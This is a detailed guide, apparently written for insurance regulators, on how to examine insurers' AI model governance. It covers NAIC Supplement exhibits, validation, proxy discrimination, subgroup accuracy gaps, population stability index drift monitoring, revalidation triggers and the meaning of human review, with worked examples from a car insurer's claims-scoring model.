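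The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, expects a bank to make a senior manager responsible for its whole framework for managing model risk. The supervisory statement that sets this expectation, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), took effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Senior managers in the UK need the regulator's approval and have a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the PRA can act against that manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A British examiner can therefore start with the statement of responsibilities, while an American examiner with Exhibit B has to work out from the insurer's description who is in charge. However, the manager responsible for the framework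 may know very little about any one model. The heads of the business areas remain responsible for the models they use, so the examiner still needs to know who owns each one.

An owner also needs the power to stop the model. In version 5.0, insurers describe how they assess a system's autonomy and reversibility, but no question in Exhibit B covers who can switch it off. Version 7.0 has guidance on whether a human reviewer has real authority to reverse, modify or escalate a decision, which is a smaller power than stopping the model. An adjuster who can overturn one fraud score can't necessarily take the model out of use. Similarly, an engineer at a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) may be free to report a problem but not to halt a training run.

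When a company stops a model, someone else also has to do its work. Mary Block of Vermont's insurance department suggested treating the shutdown of an AI agent like the disappearance of a key employee, which companies already plan for. The narrative form's question about staff cuts helps show whether a company could manage without its model. If the car insurer let a third of its adjusters go when it introduced the model, it may not have enough people left to handle 2,000 claims a week by hand. The head of claims would then be very reluctant to switch the model off, despite having the authority to do so.

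A board can act only on the information it receives. A quarterly report might accurately tell directors that the claims model prevented $4 million in fraudulent payments, but omit that it also delayed payments to 67 honest customers a week. It matters who writes the report, because a head of claims who runs the model has a strong incentive to lead with the savings. The regulator can ask for the last board paper on AI and the minutes of the discussion, and check whether the directors made a decision or at least asked a difficult question.

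The ORSA is a useful cross-check because larger US insurers already file a summary of it with their supervisor. If an insurer tells the examiner that AI is central to its claims work but its ORSA doesn't mention the risks, one of the two needs correcting. Searching the document for "AI" isn't enough, because a careful insurer may have put the risk of a faulty claims model under operational risk, in line with Imsirovic's argument that AI creates no separate category of risk.

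Exhibit B of Version 5.0 has no question about how many people do the governance work, though that number can show whether an insurer's claims about validation are plausible. If the insurer has two validators and a proper validation takes one of them six weeks, they can do about 16 a year. At that rate, the 25 systems that affect consumers or the accounts would take over a year and a half, and all 60 would take nearly four years. An insurer that claims to validate every system each year with two people is either doing something much less thorough than a proper validation or hasn't worked out how long the work would take.

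### Effective challenge

The bank agencies' 2011 idea of *effective challenge* survives in SR 26-2, where the Federal Reserve and the other agencies extend it from a model's development through to monitoring. The people who do it need three things:

- Expertise, which means enough knowledge to find what is wrong. A competent reviewer of the claims-scoring model would ask about the low-scoring claims that nobody investigated.
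- Independence, or enough distance to stay objective. A reviewer whose bonus depends on fraud savings doesn't have it.
- Standing, which is the influence to get the model changed. A junior analyst may spot the problem in an afternoon and still be unable to delay the launch by a day.

Large financial firms usually divide the work between three groups. The business unit that uses a model owns its risk. At the car insurer, this is the claims department. A separate risk function, which often includes the validators, challenges the business unit. Internal audit then checks whether the other two groups are doing their jobs. Under SR 26-2, internal auditors judge whether the firm's practices are rigorous and whether people follow the policies, but they generally don't repeat the validation. The risk function should have questioned the wrong rating of "moderate", and an auditor should have noticed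 if the risk function had accepted every rating the claims department proposed.

Independence and expertise can conflict, because the people who understand a model best are often the ones who built it. The agencies state that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk function. This standard is fair to small firms that can't afford a separate department, but it makes the examiner's job harder, because judging rigour takes more skill and time than reading an organisation chart.

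A small insurer might have colleagues on a five-person data team review each other's models, or hire a consultant. Both kinds of reviewer have a reason to be lenient, since the colleague's own models will be reviewed in turn and the consultant wants to be hired again. Either arrangement may still work, and the regulator can ask who chose the reviewer, who could end the contract and whether anyone outside the data team received the full report. SR 26-2 also warns about conflicts between the incentives of developers and validators, so questions about pay are reasonable.

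### When a supplier built the model

Insurers remain responsible for the models they buy. According to Mondaq's (2026) account of the NAIC's August meeting, they still have to decide whether a supplier's model suits their purpose, validate it and monitor it. The narrative form extends this to outside firms that use their own AI to do actuarial work, handle claims or write policies for the insurer. Mondaq therefore describes the Supplement as a possible form of indirect regulation for managing general agents, which underwrite on an insurer's behalf.

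The insurer may have neither the code nor the training data for a supplier's model. SR 26-2 acknowledges this problem for banks but still expects them to understand the model, including its design, the data behind it and its performance. The PRA expects banks to satisfy themselves that a supplier has validated its model to the standard they would apply to their own. A customer with only marketing material and a login can't do either.

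The regulator can still ask about things the insurer does control. For example, the insurer could test the photo-based repair-cost tool that came with the claims platform. It has thousands of past claims with photographs and final repair bills, and it could run the same 200 through the tool on the first of every month and compare the results. If the average estimate falls from $2,400 to $2,150, the supplier has probably changed something, and customers may be getting $250 too little. The test needs no access to the code and very little help from the supplier.

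For the rest, the insurer needs rights in its contract:

- to test the model, including new versions before they go live
- to get notice of material changes, early enough to act on them
- to get prompt reports of incidents, including those at other customers that could affect it
- to get enough information to explain a result to a customer or an examiner
- to stay on an earlier version for a time, or leave with its data

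According to Legal 500, Version 7.0 has questions on how an insurer gets enough evidence to monitor the risk of a third-party model and how it learns of material changes or incidents. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reported that regulators in the pilot also looked at change histories and at whether a company could audit and explain an AI-generated outcome. Imsirovic said that testing rights and notice of important updates can be much harder to obtain than other controls, and a small insurer has little bargaining power with a large software company. If an insurer asked for these rights and was refused, the regulator should ask what it did instead, such as limiting the tool to small claims or having an adjuster check its estimates.

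A separate NAIC working group has proposed a supplier registry shared between states, with filings, annual attestations and notices of material changes. At first it would cover only models for pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, so it would exclude the repair-cost tool. Suppliers and others have raised concerns about trade secrets, duplicate filings and whether registration would really be voluntary.

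Even a registry wouldn't show how heavily insurers depend on the same supplier unless they report their use consistently. Each insurer sees only its own contract, but one bad update could affect dozens of them at once. A regulator can see this shared dependence in Exhibit B only if every insurer gives the supplier, product and version in separate fields, because those details are very difficult to add up when scattered through narrative answers.

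### Three questions with weak and strong answers

"Who can switch off the claims-scoring model on a Saturday night, and when did someone last do it?"

A weak answer is that the AI governance committee has full authority over the model and meets every quarter. The model would score about 26,000 claims between meetings. A strong answer would be: "The duty manager can send all claims to adjusters without asking anyone. She did it on 14 March, when a data feed failed, and it took 40 minutes." The auditor should request the system log for that night and the manager's written authority, because a policy that gives somebody the power would fit both answers.

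"When did a reviewer last object to something the business wanted to do with a model, and what happened?"

A weak answer is "Our independent team reviews every high-risk model and has found no significant issues." In a strong answer, the insurer might explain that the claims department wanted to lower the upper cut-off from 80 to 60, but the reviewer objected because four in five of the extra referrals in a sample were honest customers. The head of claims appealed to the chief risk officer, who kept the cut-off at 80. The regulator should ask for the original review with the dated objection and the decision on the appeal. Some insurers with only a few simple models will have no such case, and for them the reviewer's questions and the developers' replies are a fair substitute.

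"How did you learn of the last change to the repair-cost tool, and what did you do before it reached customers?"

Many companies would reply that the supplier guarantees compliance with applicable laws and that they check its security certificate every year, which doesn't address the change. A better-prepared insurer might say that it had 30 days' notice, ran the new version on 200 of its past claims, found that estimates for older cars came out 9% too low, and stayed on the old version until the supplier fixed the problem. The evidence is the supplier's notice and a test report dated before the release. If the insurer has a contractual right to notice but hasn't received any in two years, the regulator can have it request the supplier's release history, because software that estimates repair costs has almost certainly changed in that time.

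## Asking how models were validated and on what data

A test report dated before the release proves that somebody tested the repair-cost tool in time, but the test may still have been poor. To judge it, the regulator needs to know what a full validation contains. SR 26-2 gives the best short account. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies wrote it for banks, but it works just as well for an insurer's claims-scoring model. It divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. An insurer can do much of the first two before the model affects any customer.

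### Whether the design makes sense

*Conceptual soundness* means that the model's design suits its purpose. The validator assesses the main modelling choices, the assumptions, the selection of data and the developers' own tests. In the claims-scoring model, the most important choice was to train on investigators' findings. As a result, the model picks out claims like the ones investigators used to suspect, and a validator who only checks the calculations will miss this.

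An examiner could ask, "Which other designs did you consider, why did you reject them, and what has to be true for this one to work?" The OCC's 2021 questionnaire, since rescinded, had a similar item on whether development included a "documented comparison of alternative theories and approaches". The evidence is the development document, including the rejected designs, and the validator's written comments. Both need dates, because a convincing rationale is easy to write afterwards. The usual evasion is to praise the technique, for example by replying that it is standard in the industry, but the examiner still doesn't know whether it suits this insurer's claims.

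When a model is too complex for anyone to check the theory behind it, the agencies suggest interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input contributed to a result, or benchmarking against another model. An examiner will usually find the benchmark easier to follow. If the claims model finds 33 fraudulent claims a week and a formula with five factors finds 31 of them, the insurer needs a good reason to keep the complicated model. The OCC also had examiners look for *sensitivity analysis*, in which the validator changes an input slightly and sees how much the output changes. If a claim for $4,900 scores 35, the same claim for $5,100 shouldn't score 85.

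### Whether the results match what happened

*Outcomes analysis* compares the model's outputs with real events. In back-testing, a common form, the validator runs the model on past cases and checks its predictions against what happened. The OCC told examiners to confirm that those cases came from a period the developers had not used to build the model.

The examiner might ask, "Among claims the developers never used, how many that the model flagged were fraudulent, and how many fraudulent claims did it miss?" A good answer is a table of scores and outcomes, with the dates of the claims and the model version. The insurer investigates few low-scoring claims, so it can only estimate how many fraudulent claims the model missed, and it should explain how it made the estimate.

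An insurer can evade the question by choosing a measure that makes its model look good. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, a model that passes every claim is 98% accurate but detects no fraud. The OCC's examiners were to look for several tests because each has its own weakness. Some tests check only whether the model ranks cases in the right order. If a software error added ten points to every score, the ranking would be unchanged and the model would pass. But a claim that should score 72 would score 82, above the cut-off of 80, and go to an investigator.

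The word "validated" can also cause honest misunderstandings. Data scientists usually divide their data into *training data*, from which the model learns; *validation data*, which they use to choose between versions; and *test data*, which they keep for a final check. A developer who reports that the model "was validated on 20% of the data" may mean only that they used that data to choose between versions, without anyone independent checking the model. Examiners should ask who carried out the validation and when.

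Legal 500 lists a question about whether validation is independent of development among the additions in version 7.0 of the Supplement, but the narrative form of Exhibit B already included one in version 5.0. To check the answer, the regulator should get the names of the developer and validator and find out whether they have the same manager.

### Before first use and after a change

Under SR 26-2, validation generally comes before first use. The agencies allow exceptions, such as for an urgent business need, but then expect the bank to inform the relevant people of the model's limitations and consider controls such as limits on its use. An examiner can check this by asking, "When did the model score its first real claim, and when did the validator sign the report?" The dates are in the system log and the signed report.

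An insurer whose report came later may explain that the model was only "in pilot" until then. That is a fair answer if adjusters ignored the scores during the pilot, but not if the scores delayed anyone's payment. The OCC's questionnaire included a good way to find the same problem across the whole company. It checked whether reports to the board and management counted the models in use without validation, those with overdue validations and those with temporary exemptions.

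The rules on validating models after changes have become looser. In 2021 the OCC told examiners that a bank should validate a model after any material change. The agencies now let the timing depend on factors such as how often and how much the model changes. According to Legal 500, version 7.0 of the Supplement includes a question on which material changes trigger approval, revalidation or closer monitoring, with a list of examples.

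The weak point is the word "material", because the people who want to make a change often decide whether it is material. They might describe a new set of weights as "routine recalibration", or split one large change into four small steps. A better question is "Which changes since the last validation did you classify as not material, and who decided?" The evidence is the complete change log, with the reason for each classification. The examiner can then pick two or three entries and ask to see the scores from before and after each change.

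### Exhibit C: the model in detail

In the NAIC's version 5.0, Exhibit C has 15 fields for each high-risk model. Several are simple facts, such as the model's name, version, type, implementation date and developer. The insurer also states whether it can modify the model, how the model affects the financial statements and how it reviews the model for compliance with the law. The other fields need more care, as the claims-scoring model shows:

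| Field | An adequate answer | What the field can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Version | "4.2" | The last test may have been on version 3.8 |
| Purpose | "Score car claims for likely fraud and route them" | Another department may use the scores for renewals |
| Limitations | "Trained on private cars; we exclude delivery vans" | Whether anything in the software stops a van claim from getting a score |
| Automate, augment or support | "Automates payment below 30, augments the decision above 80" | How many claims fall in each range |
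| Testing | Results on new claims, with both kinds of error | One favourable average can fill the space |
| Last test date | "10 June 2026, full validation" | A ten-minute software check also counts as a test |
| Regulatory actions | "One informal agreement, May 2025" | Action over an earlier model, or against another insurer with the same supplier |

The automation field matters most for a model like this one. The system pays claims that score below 30 without human involvement, while investigators make the final decision on suspicious claims. An insurer could call the model "augment" because of the investigators' role, but that label would be very misleading if the system decided 1,500 of the 2,000 weekly claims on its own. The regulator should ask how many decisions are automated and how many are augmented.

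The testing field covers too much in a single box. The insurer must discuss accuracy, drift (a decline in performance as conditions change), unfair discrimination, validation before launch and monitoring since. An insurer with good answers on three of these can write a full page and leave out the other two. Legal 500 reports that version 7.0 simplified the question, but a regulator who needs a firm answer on each point should still give each its own line, and ask for the model version tested as well as the date.

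The field on regulatory actions covers informal agreements and investigations as well as fines, but only actions against the company for use of "this model". An insurer that replaced a model after a settlement could truthfully report no actions against the new one, even if the two are nearly identical. Changing the wording to "this model or any model it replaced" would fix that.

### Exhibit D: the data

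Exhibit D is a table of 24 types of data, from aerial imagery and driving behaviour to medical records, voice analysis and weather, plus a row for any other type the regulator wants to add. The insurer fills in rows only for the types it uses, explaining how the model uses the data and whether it comes from inside the company or from a named vendor. The instructions cover training and test data, so the insurer should also report data it used to build a model but no longer feeds into it.

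The table is good at revealing things a regulator may not have known, such as that the claims model uses customers' social media activity, or that the same vendor supplies a risk score to half the insurers in the state. But the insurer isn't asked how old the data are, how many records there are or which customers are missing from them. A claims model trained on claims from 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic kept many people off the roads, would look the same in Exhibit D as one trained on last year's claims. The NAIC suggests that regulators request a *data dictionary*, which defines each item of data. It is useful, but it may not cover the data's age, size or gaps either.

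The form also puts age, gender and race in one row, so the regulator has to read the insurer's description to find out which of them the model uses. In version 5.0, NAIC staff removed the column that linked each type of data to a model, so the insurer now lists the models once at the top of the form. If the insurer lists six models and 12 types of data, the regulator may not be able to tell which model uses the medical records. The simplest remedy is to use a separate form for each model.

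Insurers disliked this exhibit more than any other. In a July 2026 letter among the NAIC papers, ACLI called it overly broad, burdensome and of limited regulatory value, and asked the NAIC to drop it or at least limit it to high-risk systems. Version 7.0 limited it to high-risk systems. This was a modest concession, because NOLHGA (2026), the association of the funds that protect policyholders when a life or health insurer fails, had reported in January that regulators already meant Exhibits C and D to focus on those systems.

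The limit saves work, but the regulator won't see the data behind a model the insurer has rated too low, such as the claims model. One extra question would cover most of this risk: "Do any models you rated below high use medical records, facial images, voice recordings or social media?" An insurer with a decent inventory could answer it in a day.

### Proxy relationships

A model can treat a group of people differently without data on who belongs to it. A *proxy relationship* exists when a neutral-looking input is closely tied to a protected characteristic such as race, gender or age. InsuranceNewsNet's *Switching Sides* defines *proxy discrimination* as using such an input in place of the characteristic in a way that leads to discriminatory outcomes.

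Suppose the claims-scoring model adds 12 points to any claim reported by phone instead of through the app. If 60% of customers over 70 report by phone, that group gets an average of 7.2 extra points. If 20% of younger customers do, their group gets an average of 2.4. The older customers score 4.8 points higher on average, although the model has no information about age.

This gap alone doesn't prove that the model is unfair. The insurer could compare phone and app claims within each age group. If phone claims are more often fraudulent among both older and younger customers, the reporting method carries some information about fraud. If the difference disappears, the model has been using the phone as a stand-in for age, and the insurer should remove the factor.

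Drafters should avoid the word "proxy" on its own, because bank supervisors use it for something ordinary. In its questionnaire, the OCC asked whether a bank had identified, justified and documented its "data proxies", meaning data that stand in for something nobody can observe or measure. A bank that uses the local unemployment rate because it can't observe each borrower's job security has a data proxy, even if that rate isn't a proxy for race or age.

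Exhibit C had a question on testing for proxy relationships, but version 7.0 omits it. Legal 500 reports that industry groups had opposed the question, and they had some reasonable grounds. Almost every input is related to some protected characteristic, so a literal answer could list nearly every input in the model. Many insurers don't collect data on race and would have to guess it from names and addresses, which is inaccurate and may anger customers. There is also no agreed threshold for when a relationship is too strong, so insurers might reasonably fear that a regulator would choose one after seeing their answers. And insurance law prohibits unfair discrimination whether or not the question is on the form.

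On the other hand, a regulator can't find a proxy relationship in the rest of the Supplement. The insurer would leave the age row in Exhibit D blank for the claims model, and could honestly write that the model doesn't use age. The question also didn't require any particular result, so "We haven't tested for this" would have been a good answer. A regulator who got that answer from 30 of 40 insurers would have learned a lot.

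Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, pushed hard for rules on proxy discrimination. Doug Ommen, the Iowa commissioner, thought tougher AI regulation was premature. InsuranceNewsNet reported his argument that the evaluation tool would first help regulators understand the industry, which would then inform their decisions. Learning before regulating is sensible, but it depends on the tool including questions about the practices that the rules might cover.

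On balance, the NAIC should have narrowed the question instead of dropping it. States may customise the exhibits, so a regulator can still add a narrower version: "For this model, did you test whether any input acts as a stand-in for race, sex or age? If so, how, and what did you change?" This limits the work to high-risk models and three characteristics, and it doesn't require a test for which the insurer has no data.

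### How medical device assessors ask

European medical device assessors ask about data in much more detail. In the EU, a *notified body* is an independent organisation that a government designates to assess certain products before they go on sale. Two associations of these bodies, the European Team-NB and the German IG-NB, wrote a joint questionnaire for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024). They adopted version 1 in November 2024, and Team-NB (2024) listed version 1.1 as active from 10 December. The questions follow existing EU medical device rules, and the associations have left the specific requirements of the EU's AI Act for a later revision.

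Version 1 has about 190 numbered questions, in an order that follows the life of a product:

- general requirements, on staff skills and documentation
- intended use, users and risks
- software requirements, including security
- data management (38 questions)
- model development (30 questions)
- product development, including instructions and clinical evaluation, which checks the benefit to patients
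- release, installation, surveillance after sale and withdrawal from the market

The questions on data splits are a good example for other drafters. The manufacturer must justify how it divided its data into training, validation and test sets, and document how it kept the test data out of the earlier steps. For example, a device might examine photographs of moles for signs of cancer. If eight of a patient's ten photographs are in the training data and two are in the test data, the device may recognise the patient's skin and classify those two correctly without having learned much about cancer. An examiner should therefore also ask whether the manufacturer split the data by patient or by photograph.

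A related question is whether the data contains *label leakage*, meaning something that gives the answer away. If doctors had placed a ruler next to the moles that worried them, the device might have learned to look for rulers. It would then do very well in testing but fail in a clinic where nobody uses rulers.

A *label* is the answer attached to each training example, such as "cancer" or "harmless". A laboratory may have confirmed it, or a junior doctor may have guessed it. The manufacturer has to describe how many people labelled the examples, what training they had, how it checked their competence and how it reviewed their labels for errors. It also has to describe how it monitors whether the labellers remain "capable and willing". Exhibits C and D have no questions about labels, though the claims model depends entirely on investigators' past decisions about what was fraud.

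The manufacturer should justify that the data represent the relevant patient groups and document the model's performance for different features as well as overall. The question about performance appears twice in a row in almost the same words, presumably by mistake. Other questions are whether the manufacturer examined the cases where the model did particularly well or badly, and why it didn't use a simpler model that is easier to interpret.

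These questions go deeper because a notified body examines one device for one stated use and can refuse to certify it, so the manufacturer has to prove its case before selling the device. The stated use also specifies which patients the device is for, so the assessor can check whether the test data match them. An insurance regulator, by contrast, examines a company whose models are already running. If the car insurer had to complete a questionnaire of this length for each of its 60 systems, it would have to give 11,400 answers, and nobody would read them all.

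The approval process also has an advantage for models that keep learning after sale. According to Team-NB and IG-NB, notified bodies don't currently consider such devices certifiable unless the manufacturer keeps them operating safely within the range it validated. The Supplement doesn't require US insurers to pass a comparable check before letting a pricing model re-estimate itself every night.

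The European questionnaire has weaknesses too. The associations set expectations for the manufacturer's processes but no minimum level of performance, and they do not claim that the questionnaire is mandatory. Most questions begin "Does the manufacturer…", so a yes is weak evidence until the assessor opens the technical file. The associations could not cite a law or standard for many of the best questions, including most of those on labelling, so a manufacturer might well ask why it has to answer them.

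### A gap that the average hides

Suppose the company that makes the mole device sells it to European clinics, and a US health insurer uses the same model to decide whether to pay for a visit to a skin specialist. Version 7.0 lists such decisions, called prior authorisations, among its examples of direct consumer impact. The company tests the model on 1,000 patients and finds it 92% accurate overall, but 78% accurate for the 100 patients with dark skin.

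| Patients | Test cases | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark skin | 100 | 78 | 22 | 78% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 842 | 58 | 93.6% |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 80 | 92% |

A patient with dark skin is about 3.4 times as likely to get a wrong result (22% against 6.4%). The overall figure barely reflects this because the group is small. Suppose the insurer requires at least 90% accuracy overall. Accuracy for patients with dark skin could fall to 58%, not much better than tossing a coin, and the model would still pass:

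0.1 × 58% + 0.9 × 93.6% ≈ 90%

Whether a regulator discovers the gap depends almost entirely on the wording of the question. The insurer could give each of these answers truthfully:

| Question | Truthful answer | Does it reveal the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| "How accurate is the model?" | "92%" | No |
| "Does the model use race or ethnicity as an input?" | "No, only photographs" | No |
| "Do you test performance for different groups of patients?" | "Yes, every quarter" | No |
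| "What is the accuracy for each group you test?" | "91% to 93% in every age group" | No, because the insurer chose the groups |
| "For patients with dark skin and for all others, how many test cases were there and how many were correct?" | "78 of 100, and 842 of 900" | Yes |

The insurer could also complete Exhibits C and D without revealing the gap by putting 92% in the testing field, filling in the row for image analysis and leaving the row for race blank. A manufacturer that had tested only for age and sex could answer yes to the European question on performance for different features, but the assessor would have the test results and could see that skin colour was missing.

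The number of cases matters because small groups give unreliable percentages. A rough 95% margin of error for 78 correct out of 100 is

1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.08

or eight percentage points either way. The true accuracy is probably between 70% and 86%, which is still well below that of the other patients. With only 20 patients in the group, the margin would be about 18 points, and the insurer could fairly reply that the difference might be chance. The right follow-up would then be to ask when it will have more cases.

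The regulator should also ask how many of the 22 errors were cancers that the model classified as harmless and how many were harmless moles that it flagged. If 15 were missed cancers, the insurer may have refused to pay for visits that those patients urgently needed. If most were false alarms, the main harm is unnecessary appointments and worry.

When a regulator doesn't know which group to name, a useful question is "Which group with at least 50 test cases has the lowest accuracy, how did you look for it, and what did you do about it?" A weak answer is that performance is consistent across all populations. A strong answer would include the numbers for patients with dark skin, the date the insurer began sending all their cases to a doctor, and the results of a new test on several hundred more photographs.

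## Asking about monitoring, changes and human review

Both remedies for the mole model could stop working. The new test covers the photographs that clinics send today, but in a year those clinics may have different cameras. The doctor who now sees the difficult cases may get used to agreeing with the model. A regulator therefore needs to ask what the insurer has checked since the last test, and what it did if the results got worse.

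### How a model gets worse without changing

In version 5.0 of the Supplement, the NAIC attributes *drift*, the decline in a model's performance over time, to differences between its training data and the data it now receives. Insurers in at least one state have already seen the term in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), a bulletin from Wisconsin's insurance commissioner (OCI).

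The claims-scoring model could drift in two ways. The car insurer might buy a smaller company whose customers drive older cars, and the model would then have to score many claims unlike the ones it learned from. Or fraudsters might discover that the insurer pays most claims under $1,500 within a day, and start filing false claims below that amount. The mix of claims might look much the same as before, but small claims would be more likely to be fraudulent.

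The most direct check is to compare the scores with what investigators later find, but an investigation can take months. Lenders have the same problem. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) points out that a bank that expects five of 100 new borrowers to default within a year has to wait a year to count the defaults. Firms therefore also compare the latest cases with the ones they used to build the model, which they can do the same day.

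### The population stability index

Banks usually make this comparison with the *population stability index*, or PSI. The analyst sorts cases into groups called bins, works out the share of cases in each bin when the firm built the model (the expected share) and the share now (the actual share), and adds up one term per bin:

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

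Here ln is the natural logarithm. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no term is negative and a rise in one bin can't cancel a fall in another. For the car insurer after its purchase, the calculation might look like this:

| Age of car | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
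| 5 to 10 years | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Over 10 years | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | | | 0.241 |

By convention, analysts treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate shift that should be investigated, and above 0.25 as a major shift. The insurer's 0.24 is therefore moderate, even though the share of old cars has doubled. Some firms set the upper threshold at 0.2, which would make the same result major.

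These cut-offs take no account of how many cases the analyst has. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, give the values that chance alone produces when nothing has really changed:

PSI ≈ χ²(B − 1) × (1/m + 1/n)

B is the number of bins, m and n are the sizes of the two samples, and χ²(B − 1) is the chi-square distribution, a standard reference for random variation, with B − 1 degrees of freedom. Its average is B − 1. With ten bins and 200 claims in each sample, PSI would average 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 by chance, and about a third of comparisons would exceed 0.1. With three bins and 2,000 claims in each sample, one comparison in twenty would exceed 0.006 by chance, so the insurer's 0.24 is certainly a real shift. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 cases in each sample for this test.

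Large samples cause the opposite problem, because even a trivial shift becomes statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that both the rules of thumb and the significance tests have critics, and that each has some merit. An insurer can reasonably use the test to rule out chance and a cut-off to decide whether the shift is large enough to matter, as long as it can explain the cut-off.

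The PSI also depends on how the insurer calculates it. Merging the two older groups of cars into one bin lowers it from 0.24 to 0.17. If the insurer resets the expected shares every quarter, and the change in car ages happens evenly over a year, each quarterly PSI is below 0.02 and nobody gets an alert. Empty bins also cause problems, because zero has no logarithm. If a broken web form stopped all claims for cars over ten years old, the formula would give no result, and software that skips empty bins could miss even a shift this large.

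Even a correctly calculated PSI doesn't show why the population changed or how the change affects the predictions. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. A new lender enters the market and runs a credit check on everybody, so every customer has an extra enquiry and looks riskier without being any more likely to default. Predictions can also fail without the PSI changing, as with the small fraudulent claims, where the PSI for car age could stay at zero while the insurer pays out on fraud. A regulator should ask for at least one measure based on outcomes alongside the PSI.

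### What to ask about monitoring

An insurer can fill in the testing field of Exhibit C without giving a monitoring threshold or an example. Five narrower questions about one model would get much more:

1. What do you measure, and what do you compare it with?
2. How often do you measure it, and on how many cases?
3. What result requires action, and who chose that threshold?
4. Who hears about it, and how soon?
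5. What did you do the last time the result crossed the threshold?

The second and third questions belong together. The car insurer has about 100 referrals a week, and its head of claims must act if fewer than a third turn out to be fraudulent. Even if 40% of referrals are fraudulent in the long run, the weekly figure would fall below a third by chance about one week in eleven. After four or five false alarms in a year, people would probably stop reading the alerts. With monthly figures, based on about 400 referrals, false alarms would occur less than 1% of the time, but the insurer would take a few weeks longer to notice a real problem.

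The fourth question matters because an alert may go only to someone with a reason to ignore it. The head of claims, who likes the savings from the model, shouldn't be the only person to receive the alert.

The fifth question follows from Imsirovic's remark in August that a dashboard is weak evidence if nothing changes because of it. He would look for a case in which a model drifted or gave a poor result and the company then adjusted a threshold, limited the model's use or added human review. He said two companies can have the same policy but very different governance in practice. His talk was for discussion only and didn't change AM Best's rating criteria. AM Best also has no formal process for gathering data on AI governance, so his advice is informed opinion, not based on a survey.

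An insurer may have no alerts to show because its model has been stable and nothing has crossed the threshold. The regulator can then ask for a drill. The insurer takes last month's claims, adds ten points to every score in a test copy of the system, and shows that the alert goes off and reaches the right person. This shouldn't take more than a day, and it gives the regulator some evidence about whether an alarm that has never gone off would work.

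### Which changes should trigger a new check

A *revalidation trigger* is a kind of change that the firm has decided in advance will lead to another review or test. Deciding early makes it harder for a department to call its own change minor. Legal 500 lists three responses from version 7.0, which suit different changes. With approval, a named person decides whether the change may go ahead. Revalidation repeats the parts of the original validation that the change could have affected. With closer monitoring, the change goes ahead and the firm checks the results more often for a while.

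For the car insurer, a sensible list might start like this:

| Change | What could go wrong | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| New weights or training data for the claims model | The model misses fraud it used to catch | Revalidation before use |
| Upper cut-off lowered from 80 to 60 | More honest customers wait for their money | Approval from outside the claims department, with an estimate of the extra delays |
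| Scores reused to set renewal prices | The model was never tested for pricing | Revalidation for the new purpose |
| Supplier updates the repair-cost tool | Estimates shift for some cars | A test on past claims before the update goes live |
| New instructions for the tool that summarises medical letters | Summaries leave out something important | A test on difficult letters, then closer monitoring |
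| An agent gets permission to send payments | Errors reach customers' bank accounts | Approval, plus a test of the logs and the off switch |

The model itself changes only in the first row and perhaps the fourth, so an insurer whose only trigger is "a new model version" would miss most of the changes in the table. Imsirovic argued that an AI system may now include the prompt (the instructions it receives), the information it retrieves, its memory, its tools and its permissions, so approving the model may not be the same as approving the deployment.

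Permissions are probably the easiest of these to overlook, because an administrator can widen them in a minute. Suppose an agent drafts 500 claim payments a week, and 1% are for the wrong amount. An adjuster who approves each draft can catch those five errors. If the insurer then lets the agent send payments itself, five wrong payments go out each week, or 260 a year, even though the model is no less accurate. Imsirovic said the level of approval should depend on the action, since looking up information isn't the same as changing coverage or issuing a payment. An examiner can check for widened permissions by comparing the agent's current permissions with those listed in its approval document.

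The questionnaire should ask separately about memory, because an agent that carries information from one task to the next may keep a customer's medical details long after closing the claim. The insurer should be able to say what the agent keeps, for how long, and whether anyone can correct or delete it when a policyholder asks.

A supplier's update is harder to control because it can change the insurer's system without the insurer doing anything. At the same meeting, Stolyarov, the Nevada regulator, recalled the CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which disabled the systems of airlines and other customers. That was security software, but an insurer could be just as exposed to an AI supplier that updates every customer at once. The insurer should ask for updates in stages where it can, and keep a tested way to restore the earlier version. State bank examiners have a similar concern. According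 to Legal 500, their association's September framework singles out third-party and agentic AI for closer scrutiny.

Some triggers should be independent of changes inside the company. A PSI above the cut-off is one, and others could be a new law or a severe hailstorm that brings in thousands of unusual claims. A fixed date is a useful backstop, because a model that nobody has changed for three years may have drifted a long way.

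### What "a human is in the loop" means

When Imsirovic asks insurers about governance, they most consistently answer that a human is in the loop. The phrase could describe a doctor who spends twenty minutes on a patient's file or a clerk who clicks "agree" every fifteen seconds. In version 5.0, the narrative form of Exhibit B asks whether there is a human in the loop and whether the system handles a high volume of transactions. It helps to read the two answers together, because a high volume usually leaves little time for each case.

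Version 7.0 goes further. Legal 500 describes guidance under which regulators consider the reviewer's authority and competence, and whether the review process can be shown to work.

In the guidance, authority means real power to reverse, modify or escalate a decision. Regulators should also consider whether overrides happen and whether the insurer documents them. A useful question is "What happens to an adjuster who overturns twice as many recommendations as her colleagues?" If her manager treats this as a performance problem, she does not have real power to overturn them.

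Competence means having the experience and qualifications to judge the tool's performance. An experienced claims handler may know a lot about car repairs without knowing which kinds of photograph cause the repair-cost tool to make errors. The regulator can ask what the insurer has told its reviewers about the tool's known errors and request the reviewers' training material.

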